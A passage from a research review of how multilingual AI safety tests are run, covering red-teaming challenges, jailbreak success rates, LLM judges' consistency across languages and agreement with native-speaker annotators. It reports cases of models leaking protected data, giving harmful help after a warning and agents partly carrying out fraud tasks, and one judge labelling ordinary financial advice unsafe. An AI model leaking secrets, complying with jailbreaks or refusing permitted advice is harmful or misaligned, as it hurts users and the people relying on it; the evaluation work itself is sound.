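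*RedVox* (2026), a test of models that process speech, had 18 testers in English, 10 in German, 9 in Italian, and 8 each in French and Spanish. That is nearly enough testers for such a comparison, but none of the five languages is low-resource.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has organised two larger exercises in Asia. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes the first, in which 54 testers from nine countries met in person and asked four models ordinary questions to look for cultural bias. Testers flagged replies they considered biased, and trained annotators then reviewed them, accepting 49.2% of the 829 flagged replies in English and 67.2% of the 1,380 in regional languages.

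These percentages leave out every reply that nobody flagged, so they are not attack success rates. A cautious tester who flags only obvious cases will have a high acceptance rate even with a very safe model. IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. The 18-point gap could therefore reflect less safe models, more careful flagging or more lenient annotators. IMDA also accepts that the testers' command of each language influenced the results.

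The second exercise took place in January 2026 and involved more than 80 testers from 14 countries. They tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, so the exercise provides first-hand evidence about data leakage but not about harmful advice. Each person tackled seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language, such as Khmer, Lao or Burmese. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the testers' techniques into four categories. The success rate per attempt was higher in the regional languages in three categories, by 1, 11 and 31 percentage points, and 11 percentage points lower in the fourth.

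Using the same testers in both languages is a good design because an unusually skilled tester raises both scores. But the challenges were identical, so solving one in the first language could make it easier in the second. Each country also used only one of two underlying models, so differences between regional languages are mixed with differences between models.

The exercise gives some evidence that testers vary widely. All solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six solved all seven in both. The published success rates are averages over countries, so they do not show whether testers varied more in Khmer than in English.

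### How repeated attempts create false successes

In the Singapore report, one app leaked its data on the first attempt in Khmer but only after 58 attempts in English. IMDA presents this as a sign of weaker protection in regional languages. The case shows how large a difference can be, but it is one example from more than 80 testers with seven challenges each. In another Khmer example, the same question extracted the data once and failed once, when only the protected text differed. The first-attempt leak may therefore have been partly luck.

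There is also some doubt about what differed between the languages. According to the full report, the tester used the same generic question in both. An earlier summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), lists 58 techniques in English and one in Khmer, and identifies a more complicated argument as the one that worked in English.

The number of attempts can change a model's score even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose one model always gives a harmful reply to 10% of prompts and never to the rest, while another has a 10% chance of giving one on every prompt. Both score about 10% with one attempt per prompt. If each prompt gets ten independent attempts and one harmful reply is enough to count, the first model still scores 10%, but the second scores about 65%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models in *Concerns in Benchmarking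 Jailbreaks* and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks.

Judge mistakes add to this, as the earlier example of PAIR and its 60 attempts per prompt showed. For a false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) and k independent attempts,

false success rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| False-alarm rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 60 attempts |
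|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 84% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |

Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply in either of two languages, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 1% in English and 3% in the other language. With one attempt per prompt, the false gap between the languages is 2 points, which a test with 300 prompts would seldom detect. With ten attempts, the gap is about 17 points. Repeated attempts therefore make even a small difference in false-alarm rates important, though this example doesn't show whether judges raise more false alarms in low-resource languages.

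Missed harm has less effect when each prompt is attempted many times. If every reply to a prompt is harmful and the judge catches only 60% of them, it will still almost always catch at least one reply out of ten. But more attempts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so scores based on many attempts tend to be too high.

The formula gives the high end of the range for real tests, because a judge's mistakes are rarely independent. A judge that misreads one reply will often misread similar replies to the same prompt. If the mistakes always coincided, ten attempts would be no more likely to produce a false success than one.

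Some automatic judges have false-alarm rates far above 5%. For attacks in low-resource languages, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with an LLM judge. Keyword matching typically counts a reply as a success unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. If the phrases are in English, a refusal in Zulu or a string of gibberish would count as a success. A score from such a judge is almost useless as a measure of safety, even after one attempt.

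*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports judges' false-alarm rates separately because false alarms directly inflate measured attack success. Beyer and colleagues recommend accounting for this rate whenever an attack gets many tries, and having people check the recorded successes, though they note that human graders can raise false alarms too. The Stellenbosch testers could send up to ten inputs per conversation and stopped at the first reply they considered harmful, so a tester with a loose definition of harm had several chances to record a success.

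### Software settings

The best baseline for the effect of test settings is an English test by Beyer and colleagues, in which one attack's success rate varied from 71% to 85% across reasonable settings. Leaving out the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that come before the user's message, lowered the rate to 47%.

Part of the 14-point range may be run-to-run variation, since each configuration used only 100 prompts. Five independent samples of that size with the same true rate would typically range about 10 points from highest to lowest. Chance should have produced a smaller range here because the configurations shared their prompts. The drop to 47% is too large to be due to chance.

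Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment in a low-resource language, but some settings affect languages unequally. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested in six languages whether hints that a conversation is a test change how models behave, and it capped the length of replies. Qwen2.5-72B hit the cap in 12–22% of its replies to harmful prompts in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, while replies were rarely cut off for most other combinations of model and language.

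The likely reason is that models process text in short pieces called tokens, and a sentence in Telugu usually takes more tokens than the same sentence in English. The same token cap therefore allows a shorter reply in Telugu. If the harmful part comes late in a reply, the cap may cut it off before the judge sees it, and the model will look safer. A researcher who raised the cap could change the Telugu score while barely changing the English one.

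Other settings make little difference. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measured how much AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) assist with illicit requests over several turns. By default, the testing program planned its conversations in English. Planning them in the target language instead changed the scores of two models by 0.8 to 1.6 points in French, 0.8 to 2.2 in Hindi and 2.1 in Telugu. These shifts are small enough to be run-to-run variation and are not clearly larger in Telugu than in French.

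### Repeating the whole test

A chatbot normally picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, using four temperatures and five seeds. For 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed with the settings.

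For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 92.5% of the time. The verdicts matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

Unstable verdicts on individual prompts need not make the overall score very noisy, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply on 20% of 300 prompts, and always behaves the same way on the rest. Repeating the test with the same prompts would typically move its score by

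√(0.20 × 0.25 / 300) = 1.3 points

If 40% of the prompts were unstable in another language, the run-to-run variation would be 1.8 points. Choosing 300 new prompts would typically move a score of 20% by 2.3 points. That 2.3 points already includes the randomness of a single reply to each prompt, so an ordinary confidence interval covers this kind of run-to-run variation without repeated runs.

The few published repeats are consistent with this. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for agents, ran 60 cases three times with one agent, and the attack succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of them. The standard deviation of the success rate across runs was 3.8 percentage points, compared with about 6.4 points from choosing 60 new cases. The paper also reports that results varied by at most one case in 27 of 30 risk categories, but this is weak evidence of stability because each category had only about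 two cases.

A single run is more of a problem when researchers want to know which requests fail, or what would happen if a user kept trying. A single run is also misleading at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) used this setting to test refusals in 23 languages, six of which each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. A model that would comply with a request 40% of the time in normal use may appear to refuse it every time at this setting. This systematic error would be larger in low-resource languages if refusals there are less firm.

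Multilingual tests rarely include repeated runs. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the government institutes repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese. They judged the results "sufficiently consistent" and used a single run in each language for the analysis. They also report some consistency checks in Mandarin, but none in Farsi, Telugu or Kiswahili, where the models produced more gibberish. The checks therefore covered the languages where one would least expect instability. The institutes recommend multiple runs in all languages.

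Their next joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, again with one run per model and language. South Korea's institute did test one model at 11 temperatures, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in the share of tasks handled safely. This is consistent with Larsen's results, because an average can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Seah and colleagues also found that agents could refuse one task and comply with a similar one for no clear reason.

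No published study appears to compare how stable refusals are across seeds in different languages, so it is unknown whether a model's safety behaviour is more erratic in Yoruba or isiXhosa than in English. The Singapore testers did have the impression that it was more erratic in their regional languages.

Such a study would not need to be large. Ten replies to each of 300 parallel prompts, in English and two low-resource languages, would total 9,000 replies per model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* collected 11,970 per model, with one reply for each combination of prompt, language and hint.

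## Whether LLM judges give the same verdict in every language

A model's score could change with the judge even if its replies were identical in every run. Researchers can measure part of this variation through cross-judge agreement and self-consistency, neither of which requires correct labels. Low results can reveal an unreliable judge, but high results don't prove that a judge is good, because judges may agree when they share a mistake.

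### How far two judges differ in English

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges, a HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2 13B and a StrongREJECT judge built on Gemma 2B. They ran 10 attacks on 25 models with 300 English prompts, and both judges graded all 5,269,564 replies. StrongREJECT defines a successful jailbreak more strictly and consistently gave lower attack success rates. But the gap between the judges varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. It differed noticeably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so the choice of judge can change which model looks safer.

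These figures are gaps in attack success rates, and the judges may have disagreed on far fewer individual replies, because each attack made many attempts per prompt, which can magnify small differences between judges. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was more accurate. Many of the multilingual papers surveyed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* used only one judge, so they could not have detected such a gap.

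### The same answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on parallel questions and answers in a total of 25 languages. The tasks covered reading comprehension, school mathematics, translation, summarising and dialogue, but not safety. The paper reports an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 between a judge's verdicts in different languages, but the values in its main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

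Some of these kappas understate how consistent the judges were. Fu and Liu used only correct reference answers, so a perfect judge would have approved them all. On the reading task, GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. Together, these figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. The kappa is low because the labels are lopsided here too, with almost every answer approved.

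This explanation does not apply to Llama 3.3, which approved 79% of the answers on the same task. Its kappa of 0.07 implies that its verdicts matched about 69% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

Fu and Liu also conclude that consistency is particularly poor in low-resource languages. On the reading task, kappas between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On the mathematics task, kappas between English and Telugu were as low as 0.002. But Telugu, Swahili and Bengali appear only in the mathematics task, where kappas with English were generally around 0.2, so the contrast mixes the effects of language and task. Fu and Liu also count Arabic as low-resource, while Deng and colleagues class it as medium-resource.

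LLM judges can be inconsistent even between English and Chinese, which both have plenty of data. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, four judges chose the better of two answers on 419 items. Showing the items in Chinese, or in a mixture of the two languages, changed 10.7% to 14.4% of their choices.

### Six judges on violent content

The most direct safety evidence comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who compared six judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 27B and Command A. GPT-4o-mini wrote English replies to 56 prompts about violence, extremism, self-harm and crime, and to 300 prompts that asked for advice or decisions in fields such as finance. Google Translate then turned every prompt and reply into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe and whether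 it was a refusal.

These are the cross-judge results for the 56 violence items:

| Language | Alpha, "safe" | Raw agreement, "safe" | Alpha, "refusal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 92% | 0.90 |
| French | 0.61 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 91% | 0.89 |
| Farsi | 0.56 | 91% | 0.89 |
| Hindi | 0.48 | 90% | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 90% | 0.92 |

Alpha for safety is lowest in Telugu, which has the least web text of the six languages, although raw agreement barely changes. Together, the two measures imply that when one judge called a reply unsafe, another judge agreed about 65% of the time in English and about 47% in Telugu.

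However, the sample is too small to establish a trend. On average, two judges both flagged about 7% of the English replies and 4% of the Telugu ones, a difference of about two replies out of 56. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on each alpha is about 0.2, so the fall from 0.60 to 0.42 could be chance. The true margin is somewhat wider because the 56 prompts are variations on 39 original ones.

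The French results show how much alpha depends on the balance of safe and unsafe labels. Judges disagreed about as often in French as in Telugu, but they flagged about 15% of the French replies as unsafe and 9% of the Telugu ones. If the share of unsafe labels in both languages had matched the English share, the same raw agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.50 in French and 0.52 in Telugu.

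If the decline is real, it has at least two possible causes. Judges may be worse at recognising harm in Telugu, or Google Translate may have made the harmful parts of some replies less clear. A generally poor understanding of Telugu is a less likely cause, because the judges agreed on refusals as well in Telugu as in English. But judges can easily recognise a refusal from a stock phrase, while they need to read more closely to decide whether a partial answer is dangerous.

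### Near-zero agreement on advice

On the advice items, cross-judge alpha for safety was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language. English had one of the two lowest alphas and the lowest raw agreement (74%), so a shortage of training data cannot explain the low agreement.

Most of the raw disagreement comes from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The published agreement figures imply that it labelled nearly 60% of the advice replies unsafe, while Gemini labelled about 14% unsafe and each of the other four judges no more than about 2%. The reason given in Haiku's output was that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. Excluding Haiku raises average raw agreement between judges from 77% to about 93%. The remaining judges' average kappa is still only about 0.07, because they label nearly every reply safe but differ on which ones are unsafe.

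Haiku's reading is defensible, because the researchers' instructions list advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can cause harm, as an example of unsafe content. The researchers also ask whether the reply contains anything unsafe but then define "Yes" as safe, which is confusing. Clearer instructions might have removed much of the disagreement in all six languages.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that guard models also apply inconsistent safety policies. Its own guard model has a strict mode that counts controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe.

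Language still affected individual verdicts. In one case, a user asked for the credit score of a fictional loan applicant in Nairobi, and GPT-4o-mini predicted a score between 700 and 750. Gemini called this reply safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, citing the lack of an explanation or disclaimer.

The French and Farsi advice results are identical on all six questions, which suggests a copying error. Averages elsewhere in the paper support this, because they match the language results for violence but not for advice. Based on those averages, the missing row should show about 80% raw agreement on safety instead of 77%, so the error hardly affects the overall finding.

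### Newer judges and invalid replies

More recent judges agree more closely on jailbreak replies. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 9,450 replies to the MultiJail prompts, whose ten languages include Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Fleiss' kappa among the three judges was 0.75. For comparison, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) had three recent judges and a human grade 500 jailbreak replies from South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States and Germany. Kappas between pairs of graders ranged from 0.60 to 0.84.

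The two studies' kappas are not strictly comparable because the studies used different replies, with different shares of harmful ones. Agreement could also be poor in one or two languages despite Zhang and colleagues' overall kappa. Still, that kappa is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges generally fail on low-resource languages. Their study also found only a weak link between judge disagreement and the extra difficulty of particular prompts in particular languages.

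Zhang and colleagues also sampled ten replies per prompt at each model setting. The safety of the replies varied more in low-resource languages and least in English. This is some published evidence that refusals are less stable across repeated runs in low-resource languages. But GPT-5.2 graded the replies, so if its verdicts are less stable in Swahili, some of the variation comes from the grading.

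Invalid replies cause a different kind of disagreement. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each graded a small Llama model's replies to the 315 MultiJail prompts in every language. The table gives the number of replies with each label:

| Language | GPT-4o: safe | Unsafe | Invalid | Haiku: safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
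|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 305 | 9 | 0 | 307 | 8 | 0 |
| Korean | 267 | 34 | 13 | 264 | 49 | 2 |
| Bengali | 268 | 39 | 8 | 268 | 44 | 3 |
| Swahili | 88 | 129 | 94 | 111 | 133 | 71 |

The two judges, GPT-4o and Haiku, disagreed mainly about whether Swahili replies were invalid or safe. GPT-4o judged 41% of all replies unsafe, including invalid ones in the total, and Haiku judged 42% unsafe. Without the invalid replies, the rates were 59% and 55%. In Korean, which has much more training data, the judges disagreed more about whether replies were harmful, with unsafe rates of 11% and 16%.

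These counts show only the minimum disagreement, because opposite disagreements on different replies cancel out. Javanese shows a similar pattern to Swahili, but each judge's Javanese counts add up to 335 replies for only 315 prompts, so at least one count for each judge must be wrong.

### Judges that are more lenient in some languages

A judge's scores can also all shift in one direction when the language changes. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professionally translated prompts and replies in 23 languages. It used four prompted judges and four reward models, which are trained to score replies, often to help train other models.

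The prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5. The same content received the highest scores in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew and some of the lowest in Italian, French and Spanish. The reward models similarly gave higher scores in languages with less web text.

The bias also appeared when two newer judges graded safety items. If a developer sets one cut-off for all languages so that half of all replies pass, GPT-4.1-mini's pass rates differ by up to 19.6 percentage points between languages, and Qwen3-32B's by up to 32.7 points. Testing only whether a judge picks the better of two replies would not reveal this bias, because adding half a point to both scores leaves their order unchanged. Many of the evaluators picked the better reply more than 90% of the time, but their pass rates still differed greatly across languages.

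Zhou and colleagues suspect that this systematic error occurs because judges give higher scores when they are less certain about the text, and they found a strong association between uncertainty and score. But the language still predicted the score after they controlled for uncertainty, so uncertainty did not explain the whole effect.

They warn that harmful content in lower-resource languages could pass safety filters more easily. This is plausible but goes beyond the data, because the judges graded general quality and the pass rates include both good and bad replies. Hindi, one of the highest-scoring languages, is also medium-resource by Deng and colleagues' cut-offs. The results therefore provide little evidence about Swahili or Yoruba.

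### When models write separately in each language

Most of the studies so far translated the same text. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, instead had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with the same instructions and mix of topics in every language. GPT-5-mini graded 100 conversations per model in each language, and the researchers used Kendall's tau to check whether it ranked the models in the same order across the three languages. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

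The rankings were stable for grammar, readability and fluency, with tau of at least 0.70 between the three languages. For coherence, the paper reports near-zero or negative values and concludes that judges' ability to assess it does not transfer between languages without new calibration.

The published scores do not support that conclusion. The paper's text gives a tau of −0.17 for coherence between Finnish and Hungarian, while its appendix gives 0.28. The average coherence scores also put the models in almost the same order in all three languages. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 share the top two places, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral follow, and only neighbouring models swap places or tie. Tau calculated from these averages is between 0.83 and 0.87.

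Rankings did change considerably on another task, in which the judge had to guess the settings behind each conversation, such as the industry or whether the agent was junior. GPT-4.1-mini came first in Estonian but tied for fourth in Finnish. This may be due more to the conversations than to the judge, because the instructions for generating them were the same in every language but the resulting text was not, and a model may follow those instructions better in one language than in another.

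Translating the judge's instructions into Estonian changed the average scores by at most 0.11 points, so writing the instructions in English seems to be a minor source of inconsistency, at least for this judge and language.

### Whether voting across judges or languages helps

Fu and Liu propose a majority vote of three open models and report that it usually makes verdicts more consistent across languages, but they compare the vote with the least consistent of the three. The vote did better than the most consistent model in only two of ten tests, so its main benefit is protection against choosing an inconsistent judge.

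A majority vote can also hide a disagreement about rules. On the advice items, a majority vote of the six judges would label nearly every reply safe in every language. The result would look consistent only because the other judges had outvoted Haiku on whether such advice is acceptable.

Fu and Lu (2026, *When Languages Disagree*) tested combining a single judge's verdicts in different languages by vote. They also built a "self-evolving" judge, which translates each item into several languages, gives a verdict and a reason in each, and then reads its conflicting answers before judging again. It repeats this until the verdicts largely agree, up to three times. The tests again used general tasks, such as reasoning and reading, but this time half the answers were wrong, so a judge that always answered "correct" would score about 50%.

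The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge:

| Task | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Self-evolving judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| Word reference (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| Translation (Wino-X-Mt) | 49.0% | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Reading (Belebele) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
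| Knowledge (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

Voting across languages gained about one point on four tasks and did no better than chance on the other two. A vote works best when the judge is usually right in most of the languages and makes different mistakes in each. If the judge works well in only one language, its wrong verdicts in the others can outvote the correct one.

Reconsidering the conflicting reasons worked better on every task. It also raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by two to three points on the two tasks where Fu and Lu tested those models. The gain was larger in low- and medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

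But the consistency figures for these stronger models are doubtful. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on story endings, so its verdicts in any two languages must have matched at least 89% of the time on average. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge, that implies a kappa of at least 0.78, but the paper reports 0.29. The accuracy results do not depend on this figure.

Accuracy peaked after three rounds, but the judge's consistency across languages, measured by kappa, kept rising through five. Once a judge has seen its verdicts in other languages, its agreement with them is no longer independent evidence that it is reliable. Safety testers using this method should therefore measure consistency in the first round, before the judge compares its answers.

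Translating everything into English before judging is another way to make verdicts more consistent. *M-GATE* (2026) had judges compare English text with a version that a model had translated into another language and back. Alpha was 0.90 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 0.67 for German. The judges read only English, so these figures do not measure how well they understand either language. Exact agreement was lower for Dzongkha (68% against 77%), and its higher alpha probably reflects a wider spread of translation quality. Judging in English can produce good agreement for any language, but if the translation makes a harmful reply look harmless, the judges will agree on the wrong verdict.

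### Type of harm or language

The results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues allow a direct comparison of how much each factor changes a safety verdict. The table gives the average share of verdict pairs that differed when only one factor changed:

| What changed | Violence | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Language, same judge | 7% | 6% |
| Judge, same language | 9% | 23% |
| Wording in English, same judge | not tested | 7% |

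Changing the language had about the same effect for violence as for advice. Changing the judge had a slightly larger effect than changing the language for violence, and almost four times as large an effect for advice. Rewording an English reply had about as much effect as translating it, although the rewordings deliberately changed its tone, length or confidence. The judges ran at their default temperature settings, so some of their verdicts would probably have changed if they had graded the same text twice.

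The type of harm therefore matters more than the language when judges have no common rule for what counts as unsafe, as with financial advice. Testers should then settle the rule in English before testing other languages. The government institutes reached a related conclusion in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, that human oversight of the judge is especially necessary for subtle harms and replies with mixed signals. Judges' rules are more alike for explicit violence, and the possible decline in Hindi and Telugu deserves a larger test.

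For some judges, language can still be the main influence on the verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had Llama Guard 4, a guard model, classify the advice prompts themselves. It classified 64% of them as safe in English and between 67% and 71% in French, Arabic and Farsi, but only 30% in Hindi and 32% in Telugu. With about 300 prompts per language, chance cannot explain a drop that large. For each of the six general-purpose judges, the share of safe verdicts in every other language was within 15 percentage points of its share in English.

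## How often LLM judges match native speakers, and how reliable the human labels are

Researchers compare an LLM judge's verdicts with labels from people who read the language to find out whether the verdicts are correct, not just consistent. The comparison is only as reliable as the human labels, which in many languages come from a single person.

### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* compared an LLM judge with human annotators in the ten languages listed below. Government institutes, led by Singapore, ran the exercise in the months before February 2025. The full test set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were jailbreak attempts and 448 were requests involving privacy, intellectual property, violent crime or non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and sent them to two open models, Mistral Large and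 Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and annotators at the institutes then answered the same two questions.

| Language | Judge and annotators disagreed | Jailbreak prompts in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | yes |
| Telugu | 15.0% | apparently not |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | yes |
| Farsi | 8.9% | no |
| French | 8.3% | yes |
| Korean | 6.7% | yes |
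| English, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less | yes |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | no |

This order does not follow the amount of data in each language. Japanese is in the best-resourced class of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, three classes above Swahili, yet its disagreement rate was more than three times Swahili's. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because a rate of 18.9% on about 1,400 replies has a margin of error of about two points.

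### What the judge got wrong

A disagreement rate counts missed harm and false alarms together. Japan's institute published enough detail to separate them for the 400 prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. None of these prompts are from the jailbreak set.

| | Harmful, according to annotators | Judge caught | Judge missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 of 400 | 41 | 40 | 0 |
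| Model 2 | 30 of 400 | 11 | 19 | 0 |

Across both models, the judge caught 52 of 111 harmful replies, a sensitivity of 47%, with a specificity of 100%. Its labels gave harmful-reply rates of 10% for the first model and 3% for the second, compared with 20% and 7.5% from the annotators' labels. The judge is of limited use for screening, since it missed more than half of the harmful replies and people would have to reread everything it passed to find them. The institute still considers it promising as a screening tool because everything it flagged was harmful.

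The Farsi results look similar. Canada's annotator found 27 unacceptable replies among 496, and in 21 of those cases the matching English reply was acceptable. The judge seems to have passed all 21 Farsi replies. If so, it flagged at most 6 of the 27.

In Kiswahili, the judge also marked some safe replies as unacceptable. Kenya's institute describes examples, including a reply about a hacked tax account that merely failed to answer the question, but gives no counts. Across all languages, about a fifth of replies were unacceptable on average. If that was also true in Kiswahili, and if the 5% includes every disagreement about harm, the judge missed at most a quarter of the harmful replies there, a much smaller share than in Japanese.

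Across languages, the judge and the annotators disagreed most often about replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The model explained that the hair must include the root and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted this reply as factual and suitably cautious, while the annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. In French, one model noted that removing a shop's security tag without permission is illegal, then listed ways to do it.

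Some mistakes were more obvious. One French prompt told the model to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model said it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012", and the judge recorded no leak.

The judge was also poor at recognising refusals. On the 400 Japanese prompts, it missed 159 of the 376 refusals the annotators counted. In Farsi it detected refusals only at the start of a reply, although models writing Farsi often explain first and decline later. In Kiswahili it counted more refusals than the annotators did. A study that used this judge to compare refusal rates across languages would therefore partly measure how models phrase refusals in each language.

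### Why Japanese came out worst

The published disagreement rates may not all measure the same thing. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time and disagreed about refusals on 8% of the non-jailbreak prompts, so the published 8.3% seems to include refusals. The Japanese rate of 18.9% probably excludes them. Including refusals would give 27% on the 400 prompts above. The overall rate could then be 18.9% only if the judge and the annotators disagreed less on jailbreaks, but the institutes say jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where they used them.

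The mix of prompts also differed across languages. Cantonese had only 148 prompts and no jailbreak set, which may help explain its low rate. But Farsi had no jailbreak set either, and its rate was 8.9%. Kiswahili had the jailbreak prompts, so their absence cannot explain its low rate.

Telugu had the second-highest disagreement rate, apparently without the prompts that caused the most disagreement in other languages. On the 400 Japanese prompts, the judge and the annotators disagreed about harm in 7.4% of cases, half the Telugu rate. The published figures don't make clear whether the Telugu rate also leaves out refusals. If it does, Telugu is well above Japanese on similar prompts, as one would expect from the amount of data in each language. If it includes them, Japanese still has the highest rate, at 27%.

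The models also failed at different rates. Prompt injections succeeded against the first model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English, and when more replies are harmful, the judge has more chances to miss one. A judge that misses half of the harmful replies and never flags a harmless one will disagree with annotators on 10% of replies when 20% are harmful, but on only 2.5% when 5% are harmful. Failure rates cannot fully explain the disagreement, because at least one model also failed on about half of the jailbreak prompts in Korean and Kiswahili, where disagreement was low.

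The way people labelled the replies may matter as much. In most languages, few people reviewed the replies, and they did little cross-checking. They could also see the judge's verdict and its reasons. An annotator who accepts the verdict unless something looks wrong will record few disagreements, however bad the judge is. This could have lowered the disagreement rate in some languages more than in others. It might also help explain why nobody overruled the judge on any of the 52 Japanese replies it flagged.

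Many of the replies were not in the language of the prompt. In the Japanese test, 62% of the replies to the MLCommons prompts were in English. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and the two models rarely wrote a reply entirely in Cantonese. The disagreement rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the judge reads Japanese, Telugu or Cantonese.

### Two judges and a set of agents

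The institutes changed several of these things in their next exercise, the agent test with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes used two judges and kept the verdicts on a separate sheet so the verdicts would not influence the annotators. The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%.

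This time the order of the languages was closer to the one expected from the amount of data in each. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task, while French had about the same rates as English. The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 10% of fraud tasks and 20% of tasks involving sensitive information in French, compared with 27% and 25% in Hindi. Each language had about 300 results across the two agents, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a range from 15% to 36%.

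The Hindi figures for the smaller judge are 44% and 52%, both above the stated maximum of 41%. Some of the language teams also counted cases where the judge and the annotators agreed that an agent had failed but disagreed about how, and the Hindi figures may include these cases.

Most of the judges' errors were failures to detect harm. In one task, the agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classified the request as benign. In other cases, the agent began a harmful task, then stopped to ask a question. Annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

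The exceptions included Mandarin, where both judges were stricter than the annotators. In Farsi, the smaller judge was too lenient in 65% of its disagreements with annotators about fraud but too strict in 56% of those about sensitive information. Applying the same correction to all of a language's scores would therefore make some of them less accurate.

The higher disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili may also have come partly from the agents. The Canadian team found that agents often failed to run the translated tools in Farsi and so left many harmful tasks half finished. Judges and annotators tended to disagree on half-finished tasks. If tools also failed more often in Telugu or Kiswahili, disagreement would rise there even if the judges handled both languages perfectly.

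The Canadian team also counted the tasks on which annotators gave the same verdict in English and Farsi but the judge did not, which avoids part of this problem. This happened on 5% of tasks with the larger judge and 15% with the smaller one, whose developer says it supports only English. Both figures are well below the overall Farsi disagreement rates of 22% and 27%, which suggests that much of the disagreement would have occurred in English too.

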